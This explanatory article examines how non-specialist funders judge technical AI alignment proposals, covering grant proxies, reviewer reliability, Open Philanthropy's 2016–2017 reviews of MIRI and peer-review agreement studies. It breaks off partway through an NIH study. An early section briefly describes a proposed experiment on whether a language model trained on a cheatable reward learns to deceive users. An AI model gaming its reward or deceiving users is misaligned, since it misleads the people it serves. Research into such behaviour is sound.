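# How non-specialist reviewers can judge technical alignment research proposals

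## Why alignment funders rely on proxies

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested beforehand. Technical alignment research uses mathematics, computer science and experiments on models. AI governance, a neighbouring field, deals with laws, standards and institutions, and "AI safety" is a common name for the two together. Companies, universities and small nonprofits all do technical alignment work, and much of the work outside companies depends on grants. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide published by 80,000 Hours, donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 the largest funder in the field, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million by itself. Coefficient Giving also provides most of 80,000 Hours' funding.

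Many of the people who award alignment grants cannot check the technical content of the research they fund. A non-specialist reviewer is anyone who decides or advises on a grant without being able to check this content, whether a layperson or an expert in another field. These reviewers have to infer how good the research is likely to be from proxies, such as the applicant's earlier papers or an expert's opinion.

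### What a lay reader can check

Suppose a mathematician asks for a year's salary to study debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The mathematician hopes to prove that, under stated assumptions, the system defending the true answer can always win without much more computation than it took to find that answer. This work is in computational complexity theory, one of the subjects OpenAI lists for the Alignment Project, a British-led fund of more than £27 million.

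A lay reader can see that a proposal to prove a theorem poses a definite question, that the applicant has published proofs before and that the salary is reasonable, but not whether the theorem can realistically be proved, whether somebody proved it decades ago under another name, or whether the assumptions remove the difficulty. Proof-checking software does not help much at this stage, because a proposal contains no finished proof. Once there is a proof, the software can confirm that the theorem follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe any AI system that someone will build.

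Suppose an engineer asks for computing credits to train a language model on a flawed reward (a score the model can raise by cheating) and measure whether it then deceives users in unrelated tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invited proposals in this general area, with up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. A lay reader can follow more of this proposal, because it compares the model before and after training, tracks a number that will rise or stay put, and provides sample conversations in plain English. But an experiment like this can look easier to judge than it is, because the reader still cannot tell whether the test detects deception or only a change of tone, whether the comparison model had the right training, or whether a result from a small model would hold in a large one.

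### Who decides

Most alignment funding comes from a few philanthropic funds. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, far ahead of the rest, with about $1 billion expected in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, relied on twelve part-time recommenders in 2026 and recommended 115 grants totalling $63 million in its main round. Governments now fund this research too. In the United States, two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for work on subjects such as interpretability and control.

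Some funders delegate the decision to regrantors, individuals who each receive a budget and choose which projects to fund. Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* describes budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 for people Manifund considers experts. Manifund counts 331 grants by 22 of them, totaling $5.1 million.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) pitches a public database of funding opportunities to individual donors who have $100,000 to $10 million or more to give and no inside contacts. It says that experienced grantmakers share their candid opinions of projects only in private conversations. There will probably be more such donors now that the AI company Anthropic has gone public, which lets employees turn shares into cash (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

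Specialist grantmakers are scarce, and the work is broad. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. Hazell, who had worked on governance grants at Coefficient Giving, warned newcomers that they would "have to defer a decent amount" to others. Peter Favaloro, while a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, attributed a shortage of technical safety grants partly to trouble hiring people able to assess them. Some grantmakers do have technical backgrounds. One manager at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small fund that grew out of the Long-Term Future Fund, came from technical research at two alignment organisations and a doctoral programme, according to ARM Fund. Time is also short. The training organisation BlueDot Impact decides on its smallest grants in five days on average, by Manifund's account,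 which leaves little time to consult a technical referee.

AI safety grant staff may also lack experience in traditional grantmaking. For a 2025 census on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of such staff at five funders (the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy) and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. The closest were a former chief development officer, a job that is mostly fundraising, and a few people who had worked at ordinary nonprofits. The author had a stake in the findings, having led an advocacy group that these funders turned down, and writes mainly about governance grants rather than technical ones. The census also doesn't assess technical skill. Someone with long experience at a hospital foundation would know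 how to write a scoring form but would be no better placed to judge the theorem about debate.

### The four proxies

A proxy is something a reviewer can observe and uses in place of research quality, which the reviewer cannot observe. Four proxies recur in alignment funding.

An applicant's track record consists of their earlier papers, projects, posts and grants. Funders who rely on it assume that whatever made the earlier work good will carry over to the new work.

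A theory of change sets out the steps by which the proposed work is supposed to reduce risk from AI. For the debate proposal, the steps might be that a theorem leads to a training method, an AI company adopts the method, and a human judge can then catch the resulting system's lies. A lay reader can notice a missing step much more easily than a false one.

An endorsement is a favourable judgement of a person or project by an advisor, referee or other expert the funder trusts. A funder who relies on endorsements leaves the technical question to someone who may be able to answer it, but must still decide whom to believe. 80,000 Hours warns prospective grantmakers that the experts they consult will not always agree.

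Early results are findings the applicant has when applying or produces in a short first stage of funding. They are the proxy closest to the research itself, but a non-specialist may not be able to tell a sound finding from a lucky or badly measured one.

Funders are open about relying on proxies. The factors in ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* begin with theory of change and track record, though applicants new to AI safety can still qualify if they show "other signals" of promise, which the fund does not define. The fund considers early results as part of what it calls information value. Its team, then working for the Long-Term Future Fund, first funded Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety partly to learn whether such videos could have an impact, and continued once it judged that they did. The list omits endorsements, but 80,000 Hours describes grantmakers seeking out both neutral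 experts who can judge an applicant's output and people who have worked closely with the applicant.

AI safety funders seldom calculate how much good a grant would do. 80,000 Hours reports that they usually rely on a mixture of personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the outcomes of similar grants. The advice post *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) favours putting numbers on everything, but concedes that most people's rough estimates are often much worse than intuition.

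At ARM Fund, a lead investigator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers may then add scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. An application with scores of 4, 3 and 1 averages 2.67, so it would get the grant if the threshold were 2.5 but not if it were 3.

### Agreeing and being right

Whether such scores deserve trust is really two questions, and people often run them together.

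Reliability, also called inter-rater agreement, is the degree to which different reviewers give the same proposal the same score. If one reviewer scores four proposals 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 1, 4 and 3, both prefer the last two to the first two but disagree about the order within each pair. The correlation between their scores is 0.6, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. Correlation doesn't measure differences in severity. If the second reviewer had scored every proposal two points below the first, the correlation would be 1, but the two would make different decisions about proposals near a funding threshold.

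Validity is how well reviewers' scores predict how the research turns out. Suppose both reviewers now score the four proposals 1, 2, 3 and 4, agreeing completely. Three years later, the values of the finished projects, on the same scale, are 3, 1, 4 and 2. The correlation between score and outcome is zero. This can easily happen if both reviewers are impressed by the same feature, such as a famous university, and that feature has no bearing on the result.

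Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, but disagreement among them limits how well any one reviewer's scores can predict outcomes. The standard statistical model of test scores assumes that reviewers' errors are independent of one another and of the outcome. Under that model, the correlation between one reviewer's scores and the outcome cannexceed the square root of the reliability, which is the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals. If the reliability is 0.6, one reviewer's scores can correlate with the outcome at no more than about 0.77.

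Managers at ARM Fund read the lead investigator's assessment before adding their own scores. This spreads mistakes as well as information, so close agreement among the managers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had scored independently.

### The 2015 call and the feedback problem

The field's first large grant round showed how hard it is to turn agreement about proposals into accurate judgments of them. In January 2015, Elon Musk announced a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and the institute issued a call for research proposals worth about $6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the call as the first formal request for proposals in the field. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and 37 projects received funding, on subjects ranging from autonomous weapons to machines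 that learn human preferences by observation. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to fund more of the strong proposals.

Open Philanthropy also got a voice in the selection when Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised it and later became chief executive of Anthropic, joined the review panel. In a follow-up a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy said that Amodei had argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, most of which it thought would otherwise have dropped out. Ten advanced and four of them won grants, which Open Philanthropy took as a sign that Amodei's presence had probably helped. But the grants can't show that the four projects were good, only that the other reviewers came to share Amodei's view, and he may have influenced them.

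There was less evidence on results. About eight of the 37 projects would have fallen below the funding line without the extra money. Open Philanthropy judged from their first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Across the whole round, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy still found the grant's success "somewhat difficult to assess". It had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research without changing it, a problem that a count of papers would not reveal.

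Funders relied on proxies because they could not measure the outcome they cared about, not because they lacked diligence. Open Philanthropy had already written in 2015 that it did not expect to be able to say with confidence how far the projects were succeeding. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can count malaria cases the next year and change its methods. An alignment funder wants to know whether AI systems much more capable than today's will behave as intended, and may find out only when it is too late to fund anything different. Even if things go well, the funder can't rerun history without the grant to see whether it made a difference.

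Funders learn even more slowly when successes are large but rare. ARM Fund compares its approach to venture capital, where a few winners pay for many failures. Ten grants would barely distinguish a good funder, for whom, say, one grant in twenty leads to something important, from a mediocre one, for whom one in forty does. Even if every success were visible at once, the good funder would have a 60 per cent chance of having seen none after ten grants, and the mediocre funder a 78 per cent chance.

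Funders get some feedback, and more than they did in 2015. An experiment on an existing language model can produce a result within months, and another team can repeat it. Funders can also watch organisations grow. Hazell cites the training programme MATS, which received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a student side project with five fellows. It later ran cohorts of around 100 and reported that over 80 per cent of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. MATS has succeeded at placing people in jobs, but the funder's own chief executive picked the example, and it doesn't show how much the alumni's research reduces the risk. Hazell adds that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders have to take grantmakers' word for them.

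Funders can observe mostly papers, jobs and further grants, which also make up the track record on an applicant's next proposal. If a researcher publishes a lot of work that does nothing to make AI safer, the grant will still look successful, the researcher will look like a good applicant next time, and nothing in the usual funding process will correct the mistake.

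## Open Philanthropy's reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016–2017

In 2016, before deciding on a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Open Philanthropy asked twelve technical readers to review the institute's recent work, and it later published nine of their reviews. Alignment funders seldom have time for this. MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000 under another name, turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. Its researchers worked outside universities on questions that often fell between academic subfields, and Open Philanthropy wrote that few people clearly had the background to evaluate this work.

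MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, aimed to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, doubted that people could make a smarter-than-human AI system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. A lay reviewer can follow that theory of change but will find it much harder to tell whether a particular theorem brings that understanding closer.

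### The five results

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, partly because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what one more researcher would add, and partly because older papers might have involved Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy technical advisor who had collaborated with MIRI.

Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) illustrated the problem with the digits of pi. Nobody knows the digit in position 10^100. Probability theory normally handles missing information, such as the face of a hidden card, but the definition of pi already fixes this digit, and only the calculation is missing. The standard rules therefore require the probability that the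 digit is 7 to be either 0 or 1, although anyone asked to bet would say one in ten. A theory of logical uncertainty would justify "one in ten" and still pass basic checks, such as making the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, describes a procedure that takes a mathematical statement and a number n and returns a provisional probability. As n grows, the probabilities settle, and along the way they respect logical relations between statements. One outside reviewer objected that the running time grows double-exponentially. If the procedure took 2^(2^n) steps, the number of steps for n = 10 would have 309 digits. An advisor added that a guarantee about the eventual probabilities is little help with an AI system that thinks for a limited time and then acts. Soares replied that existing theories of ideal reasoning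 describe procedures no computer could carry out, so a procedure that a computer could finish in principle was progress.

A second paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", studies a forecaster who predicts the results of computations and may wait longer and longer to learn the answers. With unlimited delays, no forecaster can be sure of keeping up with the best of a set of rivals. The main theorem is that a forecaster can eventually match the best rival if that rival's predictions are the best possible given the evidence and the penalty for errors has a certain mathematical shape. A third submission on logical uncertainty, by Vadim Kosoy, was an unfinished draft.

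Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on a different problem, self-reference. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version, but only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent, sufficiently powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply prove that a successor that reasons exactly as it does is safe. Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of assumptions, in which a program that must allow for n replacements relies on a slightly stronger assumption than its successor, which must allow for n − 1. They built a working prototype in HOL, a logic that mathematicians and engineers use for computer-checked proofs.

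The last result, logical induction, combines the aims of the Garrabrant paper and the paper on delays. It is meant to respect the known logical relations between statements and to learn from patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of the digits of pi. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements, and requires that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. In early 2016 nobody had written up the result, and MIRI asked the funder to keep it confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, but no outside reviewer saw it.

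### Dividing the judgment

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked seven computer science professors and one graduate student to judge the soundness of the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their importance for the theory of reasoning. He asked the four technical advisors (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI. This is a sensible arrangement for a funder who can't read the proofs, since a logician can say whether a theorem is hard without having a view about AI risk. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, including many conversations with MIRI staff, and everyone on the funder's side then met for a day.

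Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for the Fallenstein and Kumar paper, and that reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Both advisors who read the paper wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit, so they were reviewing it as non-specialists.

Both outside reviewers of the paper on delays disliked it, but they disagreed about the facts. The first cited a line of research on delayed feedback and noted that a 2013 result already allowed for unlimited delays. The second knew of no other paper that considered unlimited delays. The first found errors in the proof of a key lemma and thought they could be fixed with considerable effort. This reviewer estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The second complained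 of loose arguments but thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". An advisor who read the paper called its technical quality reasonable.

All three reviewers were unenthusiastic about the paper and agreed that its results depended heavily on its assumptions, but only one identified the specific errors. If Open Philanthropy had sent the paper only to the other two, it would have reached the same verdict without learning that the main proof was faulty. Reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and a funder who only counts verdicts would miss those differences.

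### The verdict and MIRI's forecast

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on Agent Foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the exception, and reviewers disagreed about Kosoy's draft. In Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisors thought that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce the whole output in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more.

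The graduate student comparison is easy to misuse. It came from a conversation rather than a scoring exercise, and it concerns how much MIRI had produced, not whether its research direction was right. The advisors disagreed about the direction. One thought the Fallenstein and Kumar paper was about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed, including proposals to the Future of Life Institute. Another rated it less promising than usual because they expected real AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems.

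MIRI had predicted, in Open Philanthropy's paraphrase, that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, the reviews were weak evidence of whether MIRI had made such progress. For example, if reviewers are unimpressed 80 per cent of the time when there is substantial progress and 95 per cent of the time when there isn't, a funder who initially puts the chance of substantial progress at 50 per cent should lower it only to about 46 per cent after an unimpressed review.

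Soares (2016) reprinted the forecast in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, and it was more specific than the paraphrase. Soares gave outside reviewers an 8 to 25 per cent chance of calling each of the four written papers good. But he gave the advisors a 45 per cent chance of seeing good progress by MIRI's standards in "Inductive Coherence", and a 50 per cent chance for the Fallenstein and Kumar paper. He was much less hopeful about a good verdict from the advisors on whether the results mattered for reducing AI risk, putting the chance at 20 per cent for the first paper and 15 per cent for the second. The advisors' doubts were mainly about this question, so MIRI had largely foreseen them.

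Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did find some, and MIRI issued errata for the paper on delays that year. Soares was too pessimistic about Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, giving it only a 10 per cent chance of a good outside review. He thought another paper, on a problem in game theory, had a better than 40 per cent chance of impressing outsiders, but it was not among the five that Open Philanthropy reviewed.

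Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected more fundamentally to judging the work by its difficulty. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to have simple cores, and he thought reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would believe they could have found those ideas themselves. He saw a complicated proof as often a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, how long a graduate student would need to do the work is the wrong measure. Many valuable ideas do look obvious afterwards, but so do unimportant results, and his argument gives a non-specialist funder no way to tell them apart.

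According to Soares, the main disagreements were probably about two other questions. He thought it was harder than the advisors did to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of it, and he thought basic research could do more to change which kind of advanced AI arrives first. The five results don't settle either question, so even flawless technical reviews would have left both open.

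Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most favourable. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that he might understand the problem better than the others and see more clearly how MIRI's work could help. But people also stay with a subject because they already believe in it, and Christiano had worked with MIRI. This difficulty is hard to avoid in a small field, where people with enough background to judge a programme have often acquired it by working on or near that programme.

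### Why MIRI got $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year when Open Philanthropy considered giving it $1.5 million a year for two years. This would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Because of the technical verdict, Open Philanthropy instead gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal.

Open Philanthropy might have given MIRI nothing based on the reviews alone. Its staff wrote that they remained unconvinced of the technical work's value after "a great deal of effort" to understand the case for it. They also worried that MIRI had little experience with machine learning and that its manner put off mainstream researchers. Open Philanthropy made a grant mostly because of MIRI's other contributions. MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, when few others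 did, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had also helped several researchers and organisations get started.

Open Philanthropy also counted its doubts about its own assessment in MIRI's favour. If the reviewers had missed something, a grant could matter a lot, since MIRI was less likely than other groups to find money from traditional sources. Open Philanthropy also hoped for better results from MIRI's new machine learning agenda and wanted some researchers in the field to be unusually pessimistic about standard methods. It gave part of the money to acknowledge the time senior MIRI staff had spent on the review.

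These reasons supported a grant but not any particular amount. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and said it chose the one that best signalled its attitude. The review had involved twelve reviewers and 100 hours of a programme officer's time, but it narrowed the range very little. It did give Open Philanthropy a clearer account of its doubts and a written standard for a reassessment two years later, when it would probably want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research's relevance, impressive machine learning results, or some other new benefit.

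MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticisms as reasonable. It disagreed about the two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues, because they had led directly to logical induction. MIRI said that either it had explained the papers badly or their importance was hard for anyone to see from the papers alone. Each paper solved half of a problem, and MIRI was surprised that the obvious methods for the two halves did not fit together. A reviewer who read only one of the papers had little chance of noticing this.

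### One favourable review

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had planned, with $3.75 million over three years. The grant provided $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate, and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. Open Philanthropy had also become less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the field.

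The reviewer was interested in AI safety, at least one close advisor rated them outstanding, and the machine learning community generally regarded them as outstanding. Open Philanthropy said it had not previously found anyone who was comparably strong on these three criteria and excited about MIRI's technical research. On balance, its other advisors remained sceptical.

The value of such a review depends on how the funder obtained it. Suppose a funder thinks a research programme has a 10 per cent chance of being very valuable, and that an outstanding researcher who reads the work has a 50 per cent chance of being excited by it if it is very valuable and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. If the funder picks one such researcher in advance and the researcher is excited, the chance that the programme is very valuable rises to about 36 per cent. If the funder instead asks up to ten, stopping at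 the first who is excited, it will almost certainly find one if the programme is very valuable, but it will also find one 65 per cent of the time if it isn't. Someone who hears only that the funder found an excited researcher should raise their estimate to no more than 15 per cent. If they also hear that nine others had already read the work and weren't excited, they should lower it to less than 1 per cent.

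The example assumes that the ten react independently and are equally good judges, and neither would be true of real researchers. It still shows why the failures matter, but Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it had asked. Its statement that it had found nobody comparable is ambiguous. It may never before have found a reader with the right qualifications, which would make the 2017 reviewer nearly the first qualified reader it had tried, or several qualified people may have read MIRI's work without enthusiasm. The four advisors nearly met the criteria themselves, since they had all co-written a well-known paper on safety problems in machine learning, and most of them were unconvinced.

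The criteria also differed in how independent they were of the funder. The wider machine learning community's regard for the reviewer was an outside check on the reviewer's ability, while a close advisor's high opinion came from the funder's existing circle. Interest in AI safety is a reasonable requirement for someone judging safety research, but it also selects people who are more likely to be sympathetic. The 2016 account of the grant does not list these three criteria, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether it had settled on them before it read the review.

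There is a fair defence of the renewal. The 2017 reviewer assessed a stronger and more complete result than the outside reviewers had seen in 2016, so the more favourable opinion did not contradict theirs. Open Philanthropy also concluded only that the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extremely valuable research was much more robust than before, not that MIRI was probably right. That can be enough for a funder looking for rare successes. A 2 per cent chance of something worth a hundred ordinary grants is worth two ordinary grants, even if most experts expect it to fail. One well-informed enthusiast can support the claim that such a chance exists, even if most reviewers are sceptical.

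Funding every project that has one distinguished admirer would mean funding a great many, since most research programmes can find one. Open Philanthropy recognised this and said it would not generally give a comparable grant to any lab on the strength of such a review alone. In MIRI's case it already had other reasons, including MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, its distinctive views and values close to the funder's own. The endorsement therefore affected the timing and size of the grant more than the judgment that MIRI was worth funding at all. It was also most directly evidence of the quality of the mathematics. The 2016 reviewers had doubted more deeply whether the mathematics would make AI safer, and Open Philanthropy did not report the new reviewer's opinion on that.

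### Calls for a panel

Early in 2018, a philosopher of science whom other participants in the discussion call Dunja criticized the renewal in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy had explained the earlier $500,000 grant at length, but explained the renewal, which was more than seven times larger, in a few paragraphs. When Dunja asked for the evaluation criteria, Open Philanthropy answered that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name.

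Dunja proposed an open call for projects, a panel of experts to choose among them and more attention to publications. In the comments, Dunja added milestones, with a first grant of perhaps five years and further money only if the team could show results. Dunja also suggested possibly funding two competing teams instead of one. A starting grant from the European Research Council, about €1.5 million, was usually enough for a team of five for five years. MIRI's grant was several times as much per year, though MIRI was also a larger organisation.

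In the discussion that followed, a commenter called Benito replied that panels suit institutions that need to defend their decisions, and that alignment had no established class of experts to sit on one. Benito also argued that an open call would encourage existing teams to describe their current work as alignment research, a worry Open Philanthropy had voiced about the Future of Life Institute's grants. Benito preferred spending hours talking to a few promising groups until funder and researchers understood each other. Other commenters pointed out that formal procedures take time and staff, and that MIRI published peer-reviewed work at roughly the same rate as Norwegian computer scientists.

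Dunja answered that a young field can still have standards. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, he was far too confident and his theory had serious gaps, but in Dunja's view other scientists could have seen that it was worth pursuing. Experts can judge whether an idea's methods suit its aims without agreeing that the idea is true. A second reviewer may also notice what the first missed.

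The two reviews of the paper on delays support that last point. But it isn't clear that a panel would have made a better decision. Open Philanthropy had in effect convened one in 2016, at considerable expense, and its members were mostly unimpressed. In 2017 the funder gave one new reviewer's opinion more weight than theirs. A panel that decided by average score would probably have refused the larger grant, which would have been correct if the sceptics were right but a serious mistake if the new reviewer was. Dunja's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. In 2016 the funder had published anonymous reviews, including some that embarrassed MIRI, so outsiders could judge the reviewers' reasons for themselves. In 2017 outsiders could rely only on the reputation of a reviewer who was not named.

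Milestones might have helped most. The funder would only have had to say beforehand what it hoped to see, not find better judges. But MIRI and the funder would have had to agree on a result that both counted as progress, and in 2016 they had not managed to do so.

Open Philanthropy adopted some of these methods elsewhere. In 2019 it chose eight doctoral fellows in machine learning from more than 175 applicants, and it later opened a call for technical safety proposals in 21 research areas, listed in its *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.

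### Later evidence

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), the funder awarded MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019. A grant of $7,703,750 came next, bringing the total for the four grants to about $14.6 million. The growing sums are weak evidence that the 2017 reviewer was right, because a committee that advised on support for effective altruism organisations set the last amount by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before.

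Logical induction did reasonably well. Parts of the paper appeared in 2017 at TARK, a peer-reviewed conference on rationality and knowledge that one of the forum commenters called respectable though not a top venue. The result counts somewhat against the 2016 verdict on progress, because it grew within months out of two papers that reviewers had found slight, and at least one leading researcher admired it. But it doesn't show that the reviewers misjudged the papers they read, and acceptance at a conference on rationality isn't much evidence about AI risk.

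On relevance, later developments have given more support to the sceptics. The advisors had strongly agreed that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are all built with deep learning. Soares had conceded in 2016 that advanced systems would almost certainly not be built on logic, but argued that a theory of good reasoning would still help people understand them. That remains possible, but it is a less direct approach to safety than the one the advisors preferred, and there is less time to pursue it than there was in 2016.

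Yudkowsky, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, later charged that Open Philanthropy had been wrong about how soon powerful AI would come and how likely it was to end in disaster, and that these errors had controlled its funding. The two criticisms have opposite implications for the MIRI reviews. If powerful AI was coming sooner, through deep learning, the advisors had more reason to doubt Agent Foundations. But the case for MIRI's kind of fundamental research was stronger than they thought if disaster was likelier because ordinary methods would fail.

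Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that it would want a case that was easier to evaluate, but MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced new research directions and a policy of keeping results private by default. Without MIRI's cooperation, outsiders could no longer repeat even the imperfect 2016 review for the new research, and had to rely on their opinion of the researchers.

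## Experiments that sent the same work to different expert reviewers

Only one of the two outside reviewers of MIRI's paper on delayed feedback found the errors in its proof, and the reviewers disagreed about whether earlier work had already covered the problem. A single paper can't show whether this much disagreement is normal. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured it on a larger scale by sending the same grant applications or conference papers to separate sets of qualified reviewers. If experts often disagree, whether a proposal gets an expert's endorsement depends partly on which expert the funder consults.

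### A second set of reviewers

*Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon, 1981) reported an early and influential experiment of this kind. It used 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had recently decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The agency had funded half of the proposals in each field and rejected the other half. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then sent each proposal to about four new reviewers, following the agency's procedure for reviews by post.

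Cole and his co-authors ranked the proposals in each field by the old average scores and again by the new ones. About 25 per cent of the proposals were "reversals", meaning they were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Random scores would have produced 50 per cent. They concluded that a proposal's fate depended roughly half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

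In *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (1985), the journal editor Stevan Harnad argued that counting reversals made the results sound worse than they were. He pointed out that the old and new averages correlated at 0.60 in chemical dynamics, 0.66 in economics and 0.62 in solid-state physics, and that counting reversals added no information beyond those figures. His point holds up, since if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 implies reversals in about 28 per cent of cases, close to the number observed. Harnad also noted that the agency's staff read the reviewers' comments as well as their scores, so nobody knows how many funding decisions would have changed.

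Harnad's objections are fair, but they concern how the finding was described more than the finding itself. With a correlation of about 0.6, the ranking of a proposal near the middle still depends heavily on who reads it. Harnad also argued that some disagreement is informative and even essential to science. Cole gave a related explanation in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, arguing that reviewers disagree because scientists in every discipline have little consensus about work at the research frontier, not because the reviewers are biased. If Cole is right, we have no reason to expect more agreement in alignment, where MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisors could not agree on what would count as progress.

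### How many reviewers it takes

A funder can reduce the effect of luck by averaging more opinions. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer's score, k is the number of reviewers, and R is the reliability of their average, which is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of k reviewers. To derive the formula, suppose that scores have a variance of 1, of which r comes from what all reviewers see in a proposal and 1 − r from their individual reactions. Averaging k reviewers' scores leaves the shared variance unchanged but divides the individual variance by k. The shared variance is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the total, which simplifies to the formula. The formula holds only if the reviewers are interchangeable and their individual reactions are independent.

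The formula's predictions are close to the results of the 1981 experiment. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993) reports a single-reviewer reliability of between 0.25 and 0.37 in that data, depending on the field and the set of reviewers. With the actual number of reviewers per proposal, the formula predicts correlations of about 0.62 to 0.68 between the two sets of averages, and the observed correlations were 0.60 to 0.66.

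Studies of the Australian Research Council found lower reliability, about 0.2 for a single reviewer. At that level, it would take four reviewers to reach 0.5 and twelve to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. One of these studies covered 10,023 ratings. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that this study concluded that funding decisions rested substantially on chance, and called the lack of agreement the most "damning criticism" of grant peer review.

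The experiment with the most reviewers per proposal found even less agreement. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used 48 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's academic medical research. The researchers recruited 412 scientists with suitable expertise, and each reviewed three applications, so each application received about 26 reviews. The researchers had replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. NIH had funded half of the applications when they were first submitted. It funded the other half only after revision, and the scientists read the original, unsuccessful versions of those.

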